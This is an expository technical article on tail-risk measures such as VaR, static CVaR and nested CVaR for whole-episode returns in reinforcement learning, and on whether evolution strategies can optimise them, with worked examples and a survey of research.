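# Static and dynamic risk measures for whole-episode returns, and which of them evolution strategies can optimise

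## Episodes, returns, tail risk and evolution strategies

A risk measure turns an uncertain outcome into one number, giving bad possibilities more weight than a plain average would. The idea comes from finance. Researchers also use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over many steps, for tasks where avoiding a rare disaster matters more than a slightly better average. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) give autonomous driving, HIV treatment, timing liver transplants and liquidating investments as examples.

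Evolution strategies are a family of search methods that can train the same kind of program. They make many slightly altered copies of the program, let each copy attempt the task, and move towards the copies that scored well. Usually the search uses only the total reward from each attempt. Some risk measures can be calculated from these totals alone, but others depend on what happened during the attempt, which makes them hard to optimise with a search that uses only totals.

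### A fixed policy still has a random return

The standard model of making decisions step by step is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward at each step, where higher is better. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

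A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The choice may depend on only the current state or on the whole history so far, and it may be deterministic or random. In practice the policy is often a neural network, and θ is the list of its parameters. An episode is one run of the policy from the start state to the end of the task, and the return R is the sum of the rewards in that episode.

The return R is random even when the policy is fixed. The start state can vary, and the policy may add randomness. *Neuroevolution strategies for episodic reinforcement learning* (Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, 2009) also allows both the next state and the reward to be random. For example, a delivery robot running the same software in the same corridor may find the floor wet on some runs and dry on others. A policy therefore has a distribution of returns, which must be summarised in some way before one policy can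 be called better than another.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the mean return. This is convenient because, as Hau and colleagues note, there is always an optimal policy for the mean that looks only at the current state and never randomises. Under the risk measures defined next, there may be no such optimal policy.

### The bad tail: VaR and CVaR

Suppose the robot's returns look like this.

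| What happens | Return | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falls down the stairs | −20 | 0.05 |
| Arrives late | 0 | 0.15 |
| Arrives on time | 10 | 0.80 |

The mean is 7, which sounds fine and hides the stairs almost completely.

Value at risk, or VaR, at level α is the α-quantile of the return, the value that separates the worst share α of outcomes from the rest. Hau and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \inf\{z : P(R \le z) > \alpha\}.$$

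For α = 0.1, VaR is 0, because the probability of a return of −20 or less is 0.05, which is below α, and the probability of a return of 0 or less is 0.20, which is above it. VaR would still be 0 if the penalty for the fall were 200 instead of 20, because a quantile marks only where the tail begins, not how far it extends.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the mean of the worst share α of outcomes. The robot's worst tenth consists of all the falls (probability 0.05) and enough of the late arrivals to fill up the other 0.05:

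$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(R) = \frac{0.05 \times (-20) + 0.05 \times 0}{0.1} = -10.$$

With a fall at −200 it would be −100. A smaller α is more cautious. At α = 0.05, CVaR averages only the falls and is −20. At α = 0.5 it is 4, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, 7.

Averaging every return at or below VaR would include all the late arrivals and give −5, the mean of the worst fifth. When a distribution has lumps of probability at single values, as it always does with a finite sample of episodes, the lump at VaR has to be split. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) avoided the problem by assuming a continuous distribution, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to distributions with lumps.

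The 1999 paper's main contribution was a second way to write CVaR. For returns it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_z \left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha} E[(z - R)_+] \right\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Think of z as a target and of $(z-R)_+$ as the shortfall below it. Raising the target by a little gains that little, and costs $P(R<z)/\alpha$ times as much in extra shortfall. The trade pays as long as less than a share α of the outcomes lies below z, so the best target is VaR, and the value there is the tail mean. For the robot at α = 0.1, a target of −10 gives −15, a target of 0 gives −10 and a target of 5 gives −15. The maximum is −10 at z = 0, which agrees with the sum above and delivers VaR as a by-product.

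This form is useful because the maximum is taken over a plain expectation, so the quantile doesn't have to be found first. Rockafellar and Uryasev had good reason to want that, because VaR computed from scenarios can have many local optima as a function of the portfolio, which makes it hard to optimise.

Finance papers usually measure losses instead of returns, so the tail that matters is the upper one, and they often write the level as 1 − α. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper uses levels 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 for the mean loss in the worst 10, 5 and 1 per cent of cases. The paper also uses the letter α for the target, and its formula has a minimum where the one above has a maximum. Converting between the two conventions means changing the sign of the CVaR and subtracting the level from one, so the robot's CVaR of −10 at level 0.1 is a CVaR of +10 at level 0.90 for the loss.

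A static risk measure, such as VaR or CVaR of R, is a number computed once from the distribution of whole-episode returns. A dynamic risk measure is a family of assessments, one for each time step, each using the information available by then. Nested CVaR is a dynamic measure that works backwards through the episode, applying CVaR at each step to the next step's risk value. Rojas and Lee (2025) point out in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that reinforcement-learning papers tend to treat "dynamic" and "nested" as synonyms, although a dynamic measure need not be nested.

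### The evolution strategy, step by step

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s. Their versions kept the best candidates of each generation and slightly mutated them. In *Natural Evolution Strategies*, Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) made the method more principled. They describe the population by a probability distribution over parameters and shift it in the direction that raises expected fitness, where fitness is the score the search assigns to a candidate.

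The version that most later work builds on is a simple member of that family. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, repeat four steps:

1. Draw n random vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, with one independent standard normal entry for each policy parameter.
2. Form n candidates $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where σ is a fixed number that sets the size of the perturbation.
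3. Run each candidate for an episode and record its return $F_i = F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)$.
4. Update the parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_i F_i\,\epsilon_i$, where η is the step size.

Each perturbation gets a weight equal to the return it earned, and the parameters move along the weighted sum. Why that should be uphill takes a line of calculus. The quantity the method climbs is $E[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)]$, the average return of candidates scattered around θ, in effect a blurred picture of F. Changing θ shifts the bell curve from which the candidates come, and the derivative of that curve's log-density with respect to θ is ε/σ. Hence

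$$\nabla_\theta\, E[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,E[\epsilon\,F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)],$$

and step 4 is the sample average of the right-hand side. As a check, take one parameter and F(x) = 3x. The right-hand side is $3\theta E[\epsilon]/\sigma + 3E[\epsilon^2]$, which is 3, the correct slope.

Evolution strategies differentiate the Gaussian density rather than F, so F can be discontinuous or come from a simulator that can't be differentiated. F can also be random, in which case the estimate follows the gradient of the expected return because good and bad luck average out. The unmodified method therefore maximises a smoothed expected return, and making it risk-averse means changing the number used as F.

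Salimans and colleagues also evaluate perturbations in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, which reduces the noise in the estimate. Each computer has the random seeds of all the others, so the machines can rebuild each other's perturbations and need to exchange only returns. With 1,440 parallel workers, the method trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On most Atari games, it needed between three and ten times as much experience as A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm of the time, to reach the same performance, though it used about a third of the computation for a given amount of experience.

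### Ranks, CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method

Weighting candidates by their raw returns makes the update sensitive to outliers. If five candidates score −200, −1, 0, 4 and 10, the update is almost entirely a push away from the worst candidate's random direction, twenty times as strong as the pull towards the best candidate. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) lists premature convergence and numerical instability as consequences of such extremes. The usual remedy is fitness shaping, which replaces each return with a value that depends only on its rank. Centred ranks would turn the five scores into −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The 2012 paper gives the lower half of the population zero weight and has the weights in the upper half rise from 0 to 1.

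Rank shaping keeps the order of the candidates but discards the distances between their fitness values, so the last-placed candidate counts the same whether it scored −200 or −2. This loses little when the fitness is already a careful estimate of CVaR. If the fitness is the return of a single noisy episode, ranking can also change which policies the search prefers.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also uses ranks, and it learns the shape of its perturbations. In Heidrich-Meisner and Igel's version, the new centre of the search is a weighted average of the better half of the candidates, with the most weight on the best. The algorithm then stretches its bell curve along directions that have recently succeeded, and takes longer steps when successive moves point in similar directions. Salimans and colleagues keep the curve equally wide in every direction and σ fixed.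 Learning the shape helps when parameters interact, but it requires a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which is a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

The cross-entropy method, which Wierstra and colleagues credit to Rubinstein and Kroese (2004), samples candidates, keeps an elite share (the best tenth, say), refits the sampling distribution to that elite and repeats. It takes no gradient step and ignores every candidate outside the elite.

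### What the search can do without

These methods do not need a value function, the learned forecast of future reward that much of reinforcement learning relies on. They also do not have to work out which action in a long episode earned the reward, or discount later rewards to keep the estimates stable. Salimans and colleagues argue that this matters most in long episodes, because the variance of the gradient estimate in ordinary policy-gradient methods, which explore by randomising actions, grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding term for an evolution strategy does not depend on the number of steps.

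Almost any numerical score can serve as the fitness. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ask a language model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. The reward is 2 if the model claims to know the answer and gets it right, 0 if it claims to know and gets it wrong, and 1 if it doesn't claim to know. Because the two conversations are unconnected, backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a network, has no path through them, but an evolution strategy doesn't need one.

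Heidrich-Meisner and Igel write that the fitness may be the return of one episode or some statistic of the returns from several. CVaR is such a statistic, so it can serve as the fitness. They add that the standard form of their method does not use the rewards within an episode. Most dynamic risk measures depend on those rewards.

### Where such search stands now

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to tune every parameter of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, overturning the long-accepted view that these methods stop being practical at a few million. It used 30 candidates per step, where earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. It dropped mirrored sampling and replaced ranks with z-scores, which, unlike ranks, preserve the relative distances between candidates' scores. Each perturbation's weight is its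 candidate's score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO, both reinforcement-learning methods. If anything, the comparison favoured PPO and GRPO, because each had its settings tuned separately while the evolution strategy used one fixed set.

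One puzzle is weak evidence, though, and *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises the study for relying on a single dataset and not properly examining how the models degrade during training. The gap nearly disappears on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an average of 72.07 per cent for a plain evolution strategy, 73.26 for GRPO and 73.53 for their own improved version. Evolution strategies therefore seem competitive with reinforcement learning.

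Larger populations now need less computation as well. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) builds each perturbation of a weight matrix from the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this can require about 8,000 random numbers per candidate instead of the almost 17 million in a full perturbation. Kaya and Hashemi calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) that, under a locally linear model of the fitness, this method adds only 0.098 per cent to the variance of the estimated gradient at this width. They tested an improved variant on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

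Until recently, it was unclear how evolution strategies could optimise billions of parameters with 30 candidates. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that some perturbations beat the current parameters. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is unnecessary. In long stretches of its runs, nearly every candidate scores below its parent, yet the parent keeps improving. In so many dimensions, all perturbations have almost the same length, so being perturbed lowers every candidate's score by about the same amount. The z-score subtracts this shared drop and leaves the differences between directions.

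Those differences are all the search has to go on, and noise in the scores eats into them. In the simplest noisy model that Dailey and colleagues analyse, where fitness is locally linear, the expected progress per step along the true gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}},$$

where s is the spread in scores that comes from real differences between candidates and $\sigma_\xi$ is the spread that comes from noise. With three times as much noise as real difference, progress drops to about a third. The noise in their experiments comes from fine-grained roughness in the fitness, but luck within episodes would enter the formula in the same way. That bears directly on any fitness estimated from a handful of bad episodes.

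The language-model experiments have largely excluded such luck. Qiu and colleagues have each candidate always choose its most probable next word, so it answers a given question the same way every time, and Dailey and colleagues score candidates by average accuracy over a batch of problems. These runs therefore optimise a mean. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares trained models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. This goes beyond the mean, but it reflects the best outcomes rather than the worst.

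## Static CVaR: the plan it favours, and why the plan can look wrong midway

Unlike a plan that maximises the mean return, a plan that maximises the CVaR of the whole-episode return may need to remember earlier steps, and may no longer look best midway through the episode. A task with two rewards shows both problems.

### A task with two rewards

The first reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the policy cannot affect it. Both rewards lead to the same state, where the policy chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 2, and a risky action, which gives 10 or −4 with equal probability. This example uses α = 0.5, so CVaR is the mean of the worse half of the returns.

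| Policy | Returns and their probabilities | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 2 (½), 12 (½) | 7 | 2 |
| Always risky | −4, 6, 10, 20 (¼ each) | 8 | 1 |
| Risky only after a 10 | 2 (½), 6 (¼), 20 (¼) | 7.5 | 2 |
| Risky only after a 0 | −4 (¼), 10 (¼), 12 (½) | 7.5 | 3 |

The last policy has the highest static CVaR. Its worse half consists of exactly the episodes that began with a 0, and in those the gamble yields 3 on average and the safe action yields 2. After a 10 it should play safe, because a lost gamble there gives a return of 6, which would replace a return of 10 in the worse half.

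A policy that sees only the current state can't do this, since it has to treat both first rewards alike. It can still randomise. Suppose it takes the risky action with probability p. Then a return of −4 has probability p/4, a return of 2 has probability (1 − p)/2 and a return of 6 has probability p/4. These add up to exactly one half, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.5} = \frac{1}{0.5}\left[\frac{p}{4}(-4) + \frac{1-p}{2}(2) + \frac{p}{4}(6)\right] = 2 - p.$$

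Any amount of gambling makes things worse, and the best policy without memory is always safe, at 2.

Now let the policy see the first reward, and let it gamble with probability u after a 0 and with probability v after a 10. The same bookkeeping gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.5} = 2 + u - 2\min(u, v).$$

Setting u = v = p gives 2 − p again. The maximum is 3, at u = 1 and v = 0, so a policy that can tell the two cases apart gains nothing by choosing at random. The general reason is that CVaR is convex in the probability distribution, so a mixture of two return distributions never scores above the better of the two. Hau and colleagues use this convexity in one of their proofs.

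### Recomputing CVaR midway

Suppose the first reward was 0, and we now compute CVaR at level 0.5 for the remaining reward. The safe action scores 2, and the risky action scores −4 because the worse half of its outcomes is the loss. So the safe action looks better, although the plan that was best at the start takes the risky one. After a first reward of 10, the safe action again has the higher CVaR, and the plan also takes it.

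Static CVaR is therefore not time-consistent. Under a time-consistent risk measure, an option that ranks at least as high as another in every situation that can arise later also ranks at least as high now. Here "always safe" scores at least as high as the plan in both situations that can follow the first reward, but scores lower at the start (2 against 3).

The two calculations average over different sets of episodes. At the start, the worse half means half of all episodes, and lost gambles make up only half of that tail, with won gambles making up the rest. After a first reward of 0, the worse half means half of the episodes that began badly, and lost gambles fill it completely. (Nested CVaR takes this second view at every step, so it plays safe.)

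A plan that is best at the start can also look wrong midway at levels other than 0.5. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-period example with a level of 0.1 in terms of returns. The best plan has a CVaR of 0.7 and the runner-up has 0. The best plan's worst tenth contains a loss of 2 with probability 0.01 and a gain of 1 with probability 0.09. When CVaR is recalculated from the state where the plan requires taking that chance, it is −2 for the planned action and 0 for the alternative. The loss made up a tenth of the tail at the start, but once the episode reaches that state, the loss is likely enough to fill the tail by itself.

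Following the fresh calculation can be very expensive. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, describe a task with two states in a row that offer the same choice: lose 5 for certain, or gamble on 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. At level 0.1 a single gamble has a CVaR of −10, which is worse than −5. An algorithm that applies CVaR to the remaining return in each state therefore loses 5 twice and ends on −10. Gambling both times gives −20 with probability only 0.01, and the other nine-tenths of the tail are returns of 90:

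$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{0.01 \times (-20) + 0.09 \times 90}{0.1} = 79.$$

(The paper gives 7.9 because it leaves out the division by 0.1.) This plan gambles in both states whatever happens, so it needs no memory. Time inconsistency and the need for memory are therefore separate problems.

Several published methods in distributional reinforcement learning pick the action with the best CVaR in each state, as the algorithm that ends on −10 does. This is easy for them because they learn the whole distribution of future returns instead of its mean. Moghimi and Ku (2025) warn in *Beyond CVaR* that the resulting policies optimise neither a static nor a dynamic risk measure.

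### Indifferent above a target, risk-neutral below it

Rockafellar and Uryasev's target form of CVaR explains what the best plan is doing. It is already a maximum over targets z, so maximising over policies as well gives two maxima, and two maxima can change places:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_z \left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi E[(z - R)_+] \right\}.$$

Once z is fixed, then, the policy has one job, which is to keep the expected shortfall small.

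Let y be the running return, the reward collected so far. The policy still needs w = z − y to reach the target z. If every possible continuation earns at least w, the shortfall is zero whatever the policy does, so all actions are equally good. If no continuation earns more than w, the shortfall is w minus the remaining reward. Minimising its expected value then means maximising the mean remaining reward, so the policy is risk-neutral. The policy is risk-averse only between these cases, when some continuations earn more than w and others earn less, because a gamble's losses count in full but any winnings above the target don't reduce the shortfall.

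Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, place CVaR in a family called optimised certainty equivalents. Each measure in this family is calculated by choosing a sure amount z and applying a concave utility function to the difference between the return and z. For CVaR, that function is flat when the return is above z and has slope 1/α when it is below. The kink where the return equals z is the only source of risk aversion.

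Take z = 10 in the two-reward task. After a 0, the policy needs 10 more. The safe action leaves a shortfall of 8, while the risky action leaves a shortfall of 14 half the time and none otherwise. The risky action is better because its average shortfall is 7. After a 10, the policy needs nothing more, so the safe action is better: it has no shortfall, while the risky one has an average shortfall of 2. In general, the risky action is better when the policy needs more than 8, and the safe action is better when it needs less, unless the return already exceeds z by more than 4. In that case the choice makes no difference, because even the risky action's worse outcome keeps the return above z.

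Moghimi and Ku describe the same shift as a change of risk level during the episode. The plan begins by maximising CVaR at level 0.5, but after a 0 it acts as if it were maximising CVaR at level 1, which is the plain mean. A bad start makes a CVaR-optimal policy less cautious, which surprises people who expect a risk-averse policy to become more careful as things go wrong.

Static CVaR also ignores differences between returns above the target. Suppose the first reward were 0 or 20. The plan would still gamble after a 0, with a CVaR of 3. After a 20 it could play safe, gamble or throw away 10 points, and the CVaR would still be 3, because all of those returns stay out of the worse half. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and proposes maximising the mean among them. A search that scores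 candidates by CVaR alone would not favour the one that collects the extra reward. Adding a small multiple of the mean to the fitness would break such ties.

### Adding the running return to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, turned this reasoning into a solution method ("average value at risk" is another name for CVaR). They work with costs. For rewards the method goes as follows:

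1. Fix a target z.
2. Add a second component w to the state. It starts at z, and after each reward r it drops to w − r.
3. Pay no reward during the episode, and charge a penalty of $(w)_+$ at the end. Minimising the expected penalty is now an ordinary Markov decision process, which dynamic programming can solve backwards from the last step.
4. Repeat for other targets, and keep the z with the highest value of z minus the expected penalty divided by α.

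If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, step 2 becomes (w − r)/γ, so that the gap is measured in units of the next step's rewards.

Bäuerle and Ott prove that, for a fixed target, no policy that uses the whole history can beat the best policy that looks only at the state, w and the number of steps left. They call w a "sufficient statistic" because the decision needs no other information about earlier steps. A best policy and a best target exist under standard conditions, such as bounded costs. In a repeated casino game that they solve numerically, the distribution of final capital narrows and the chance of ruin falls as the risk level becomes more cautious.

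The search over targets in step 4 can be difficult. In the two-reward task, the best achievable value as a function of z rises to 2 at z = 2, stays flat until z = 8, climbs to 3 at z = 10, stays there until z = 12 and then falls. A local search that starts between 2 and 8 has no slope to follow in either direction.

This matters for methods that adjust the target during training. *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) describes one. The method collects a batch of episodes, sets the target z to the batch's VaR, adds the running total and the current discount to every state, runs any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on the altered episodes, and repeats. It also handles the entropic risk measure and mean-variance, but it is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum. Suppose it has reached "always safe" in the two-reward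 task, where the returns are 2 and 12. Every target from 2 to 12 is then equally good for the current policy. If the target is set below 8, "always safe" remains the best response and the policy doesn't change. If it is set above 8, the next policy gambles after a 0 and reaches a CVaR of 3.

### What an evolved network has to see

To use this method, a network evolved for a single α needs the running return as an input. It doesn't need the target z as well, because z is then a constant that the weights can absorb. A network that should serve several targets needs w instead.

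Time is the second input, if the observations don't already reveal it. Needing 10 more points with one step left differs from needing them with a hundred steps left, and Bäuerle and Ott's solution for a fixed number of steps has a separate rule for each step. With discounting, Bisi and colleagues supply the current discount, which gives the same information.

Recurrent memory can replace both if the network observes the rewards, or something from which it can work them out, because it could then learn to add them up. Zhou and colleagues go further and let the policy depend on the whole history, which is safe but means the policy has far more to learn than one sum. In a simulator, the program already has the running return. A deployed robot may not have it, and then the designers must compute the reward on board or train the policy on signals that the robot will have.

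Adding the running return as an input greatly increases the computation that dynamic programming needs. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, report that researchers consider the method inefficient in practice, because it requires a value for every point of an unbounded, continuous state space. An evolution strategy doesn't compute these values. It only needs the network to take the running return, suitably scaled, as one more input.

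In the two-reward task, a network without the running return as an input faces the slope 2 − p, so the search moves towards "always safe" and stops at a CVaR of 2. Nothing in the returns indicates that 3 was possible. With the running return as an input, the search can change u without changing v. Starting from "always safe", CVaR is then 2 + u, so the search can follow the slope up to 3.

Sometimes the policy needs only the ordinary state, which may already include how much it has spent, for instance as a fuel gauge reading. Moghimi and Ku mention work by Lim and Malik (2022) on a special setting in which a CVaR-optimal policy needs no extra input. A simple test is to run the search with and without the running return as an input and compare the CVaR on fresh episodes.

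### Why a running risk level can't replace the running return

There is a rival to the running return. Instead of tracking how much reward is still missing, a policy could track how cautious it should be from here on. The idea rests on a theorem of Pflug and Pichler. If the next state is s with probability $p_s$, the CVaR of a fixed policy splits into the CVaRs that follow each state:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_\zeta \sum_s \zeta_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(R \mid s).$$

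The weights $\zeta_s$ add up to one, and none may exceed $p_s/\alpha$. We can think of them as set by an opponent who decides what share of the tail each state supplies. The larger a state's share, the closer its own risk level comes to 1. For the best plan in the two-reward task, the opponent gives the whole tail to the episodes that began with a 0. The risk level there is 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1, so CVaR is again the plain mean.

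A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a grid can cover it easily, whereas the running return has no natural bounds. In 2015 Chow and colleagues used the theorem to build a dynamic programme that searches for the best policy. Many papers adopted it, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles, but Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can fail however fine the grid is.

In the counterexample, an episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α = 0.5. State 2 gives a return of 10. In state 1, the policy can choose a certain return of 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. If it chooses the certain 0, the worse half of the returns is all zeros, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worse half contains −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so CVaR is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore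 0, but the dynamic programme gives 4.

To see where the 4 comes from, let x be the share of the tail that the opponent gives to state 1. The split then values the certain 0 at 10 − 10x, and the gamble at 10 − 60x or 90x − 50, whichever is larger. Against a policy that always takes the certain 0, the opponent's best choice is x = 1, which gives the correct 0. Against one that always gambles, it is x = 0.4, which gives the correct −14. But the dynamic programme finds the best action separately for each risk level, which in effect lets the policy's action depend on x. The opponent's best choice is then x = 0.6, where both actions are worth 4. A real policy must commit to an action in state 1 before anyone knows which of its returns will form the tail. Because the two actions tie at x = 0.6, the calculation also gives no reason to avoid the gamble.

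The correct problem is a maximum over policies of a minimum over splits, but the dynamic programme computes a minimum of maxima, which can be larger. The theorem still holds for evaluating a fixed policy, which Hau and colleagues suspect is why the mistake went unnoticed for so long. The problem doesn't arise for VaR, because its split uses a maximum where CVaR's uses a minimum, and two maxima can be swapped. Solutions that track the running return avoid the problem for the same reason.

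Godbout and Durand traced the failure to policies whose action depends on the tracked risk level. For such a policy, the dynamic programme's value can exceed the true CVaR but is never below it. They use an example from Hau and colleagues in which the critical state has three actions. At level 0.5 the computed policy takes the second action there. The worse half of that policy's returns comes entirely from this state, which corresponds to a risk level of 1. But at level 1 the policy takes the first action, so no assignment of levels is consistent with both its action and its returns.

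Their second result shows that the method can't be relied on to produce one policy for all risk levels, which was its main attraction. In the same example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a current level of 0.5 in the critical state, but each has a different best action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the current level therefore can't choose the best action for all three. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

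An evolution strategy with CVaR as its fitness does this anyway, and it avoids the error in the dynamic programme. It runs a candidate, collects the returns and averages the lowest ones. It fixes the candidate's behaviour before sorting the returns to find the tail, so it takes the maximum and the minimum in the correct order. Given enough episodes of the counterexample, the certain 0 scores 0 and the gamble scores −14, and no candidate can score 4. A small sample can still mislead the search. More episodes reduce this sampling error, whereas a finer grid of risk levels doesn't reduce the dynamic programme's error.

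### Does it matter for a policy that never re-decides?

The usual worry about time inconsistency is that a decision-maker will make a plan, recompute the risk midway and abandon the plan. Investors and project managers do this, and so do algorithms that compute a CVaR at every step.

An evolved policy with fixed weights does not reassess its plan during an episode. It maps inputs to actions and computes no risk measure. If the search found the plan "gamble after a 0", the network follows it. Economists call a plan precommitted if someone chooses it at the start and it stays in force even where a fresh assessment would favour something else. Coache and colleagues describe the solutions of static problems as "optimal precommitment strategies". Human planners need contracts or willpower to keep to such a plan, but a frozen network needs neither because its weights don't change.

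Bäuerle and Ott point out that time consistency has several meanings, and CVaR satisfies one of them. If the designer expresses risk aversion by choosing the target z instead of α, the target for the rest of the episode falls by each reward received, and the original plan is still optimal for the new target. With z = 10 and a first reward of 0, the gamble falls short of the target by 7 on average and the safe action by 8, both at the start and midway. The inconsistency arises only when the designer goes back to α and computes a new target for the rest of the episode.

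A stronger form of the objection remains. Bäuerle and Ott cite a definition by Shapiro (2009) that requires the best current action not to depend on paths that can no longer happen. If the first reward in the example is changed to 0 or −10, 0 becomes the better start, and the best plan gambles after −10 and plays safe after 0. The state, the running return and the available choices after a 0 are the same as before, but the best action has reversed because of a reward that this episode did not receive. Anyone who judges the system by its whole record of episodes should accept this, since the record includes the other episodes, but someone who has to live with the outcome of one particular episode may find it hard to accept.

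A November 2026 result makes "time-inconsistent" seem an even weaker criticism. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) start from any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, meaning that for every alternative there is some event of positive probability on which the given policy does at least as well. They construct a nested risk measure under which that policy is time-consistent. For each alternative, they condition on such an event and measure how much worse the alternative does there than the given policy. The given policy scores zero at every stage by construction, and no alternative can score below zero.

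After a 0, the construction finds an event on which the gamble beats the safe action: the gamble wins and comes out ahead by 8. The constructed measure favours the plan because of the cases in which the gamble wins. One could defend "always safe" in the same way, using the event that the gamble loses. Almost any sensible policy is therefore time-consistent under some measure, so you can't use time consistency to decide which policy to choose. Shapiro and Li say that their measures depend on the given policy and are not law-invariant, meaning they depend on more than the probability distribution of the outcomes. An operator who recomputes ordinary CVaR midway will still object to the gamble.

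### When the objection comes back

The first practical difficulty arises when an operator watches the two-reward task and overrides the network whenever a CVaR recomputed midway is higher for another action. After every 0 the operator switches to the safe action, so the network and operator together follow the "always safe" policy. This gives a CVaR of 2, whereas the network alone would have had 3.

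Interrupting a plan can even be worse than never starting it. In Zhou and colleagues' task, if the network takes the first gamble and the operator forbids the second, the return is 95 with probability 0.9 and −15 with probability 0.1, so the CVaR at level 0.1 is −15. It would have been 79 with two gambles and −10 with none. If operators will intervene, the training simulator should include their rule for doing so. The returns then come from the network and the operator together, and the search can find a policy that does well under supervision. Showing the operator the target and the running return might also help, since the plan is hard to understand without them.

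Further learning can cause the same problem. An evolution strategy that updates the weights only between complete episodes does not change the plan during an episode. But engineers often restart training from saved states in the middle of a task, to save time or to practise a difficult part. If the running return is reset to zero at the restart, the second half of the two-reward task becomes a separate episode, in which safe scores 2 and risky scores −4, so the network learns to play safe instead of following the original plan. Restoring the running return with the saved state and holding z fixed prevents this. That remedy does not work for a policy that keeps adapting during deployment by recomputing the CVaR of the remaining rewards, because the policy makes the decision again each time.

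The third difficulty is that someone has to define an episode. Both states in Zhou and colleagues' task offer the same choice, but CVaR at level 0.1 favours never gambling if each choice is its own episode, and gambling both times if the two choices form one episode. The effect grows with episode length. When an episode adds up many independent gambles, the average return per gamble is close to the mean even in the worst tenth of episodes, so a cautious α produces nearly risk-neutral behaviour. For a delivery robot, an episode could be one delivery, one shift or one battery charge, and that choice can affect the robot's caution as much as α does. An episode should therefore group only outcomes where good results can make up for bad ones. If one fall down the stairs is a disaster however well the other deliveries go, each delivery should be its own episode.

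Some systems have no natural end. Rojas and Lee study continual learning, in which an agent adapts indefinitely, and they require that a risk assessment be computable with finite memory and that new observations keep influencing it. A static measure with a fixed end leaves out everything after that end, and one without a fixed end needs unlimited memory. Rojas and Lee argue that nested measures fail too, because time consistency stops later observations from changing how risky one option is relative to another. This claim seems too strong, because a time-consistent measure can still rank two options differently after different observations. But their point about static measures holds. For a system that never stops, the static CVaR of "the return" has no definite meaning until someone chooses an end point.

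## Nested risk measures: assessing risk at every step

Static CVaR can prefer one of two options at the start of an episode and the other midway through, whatever happens in between. Nested risk measures rule this out by calculating the current risk value from the risk values at the next step. However, α then no longer describes a share of episodes, and the length of a time step affects which policy is best.

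### From time consistency to a recursion

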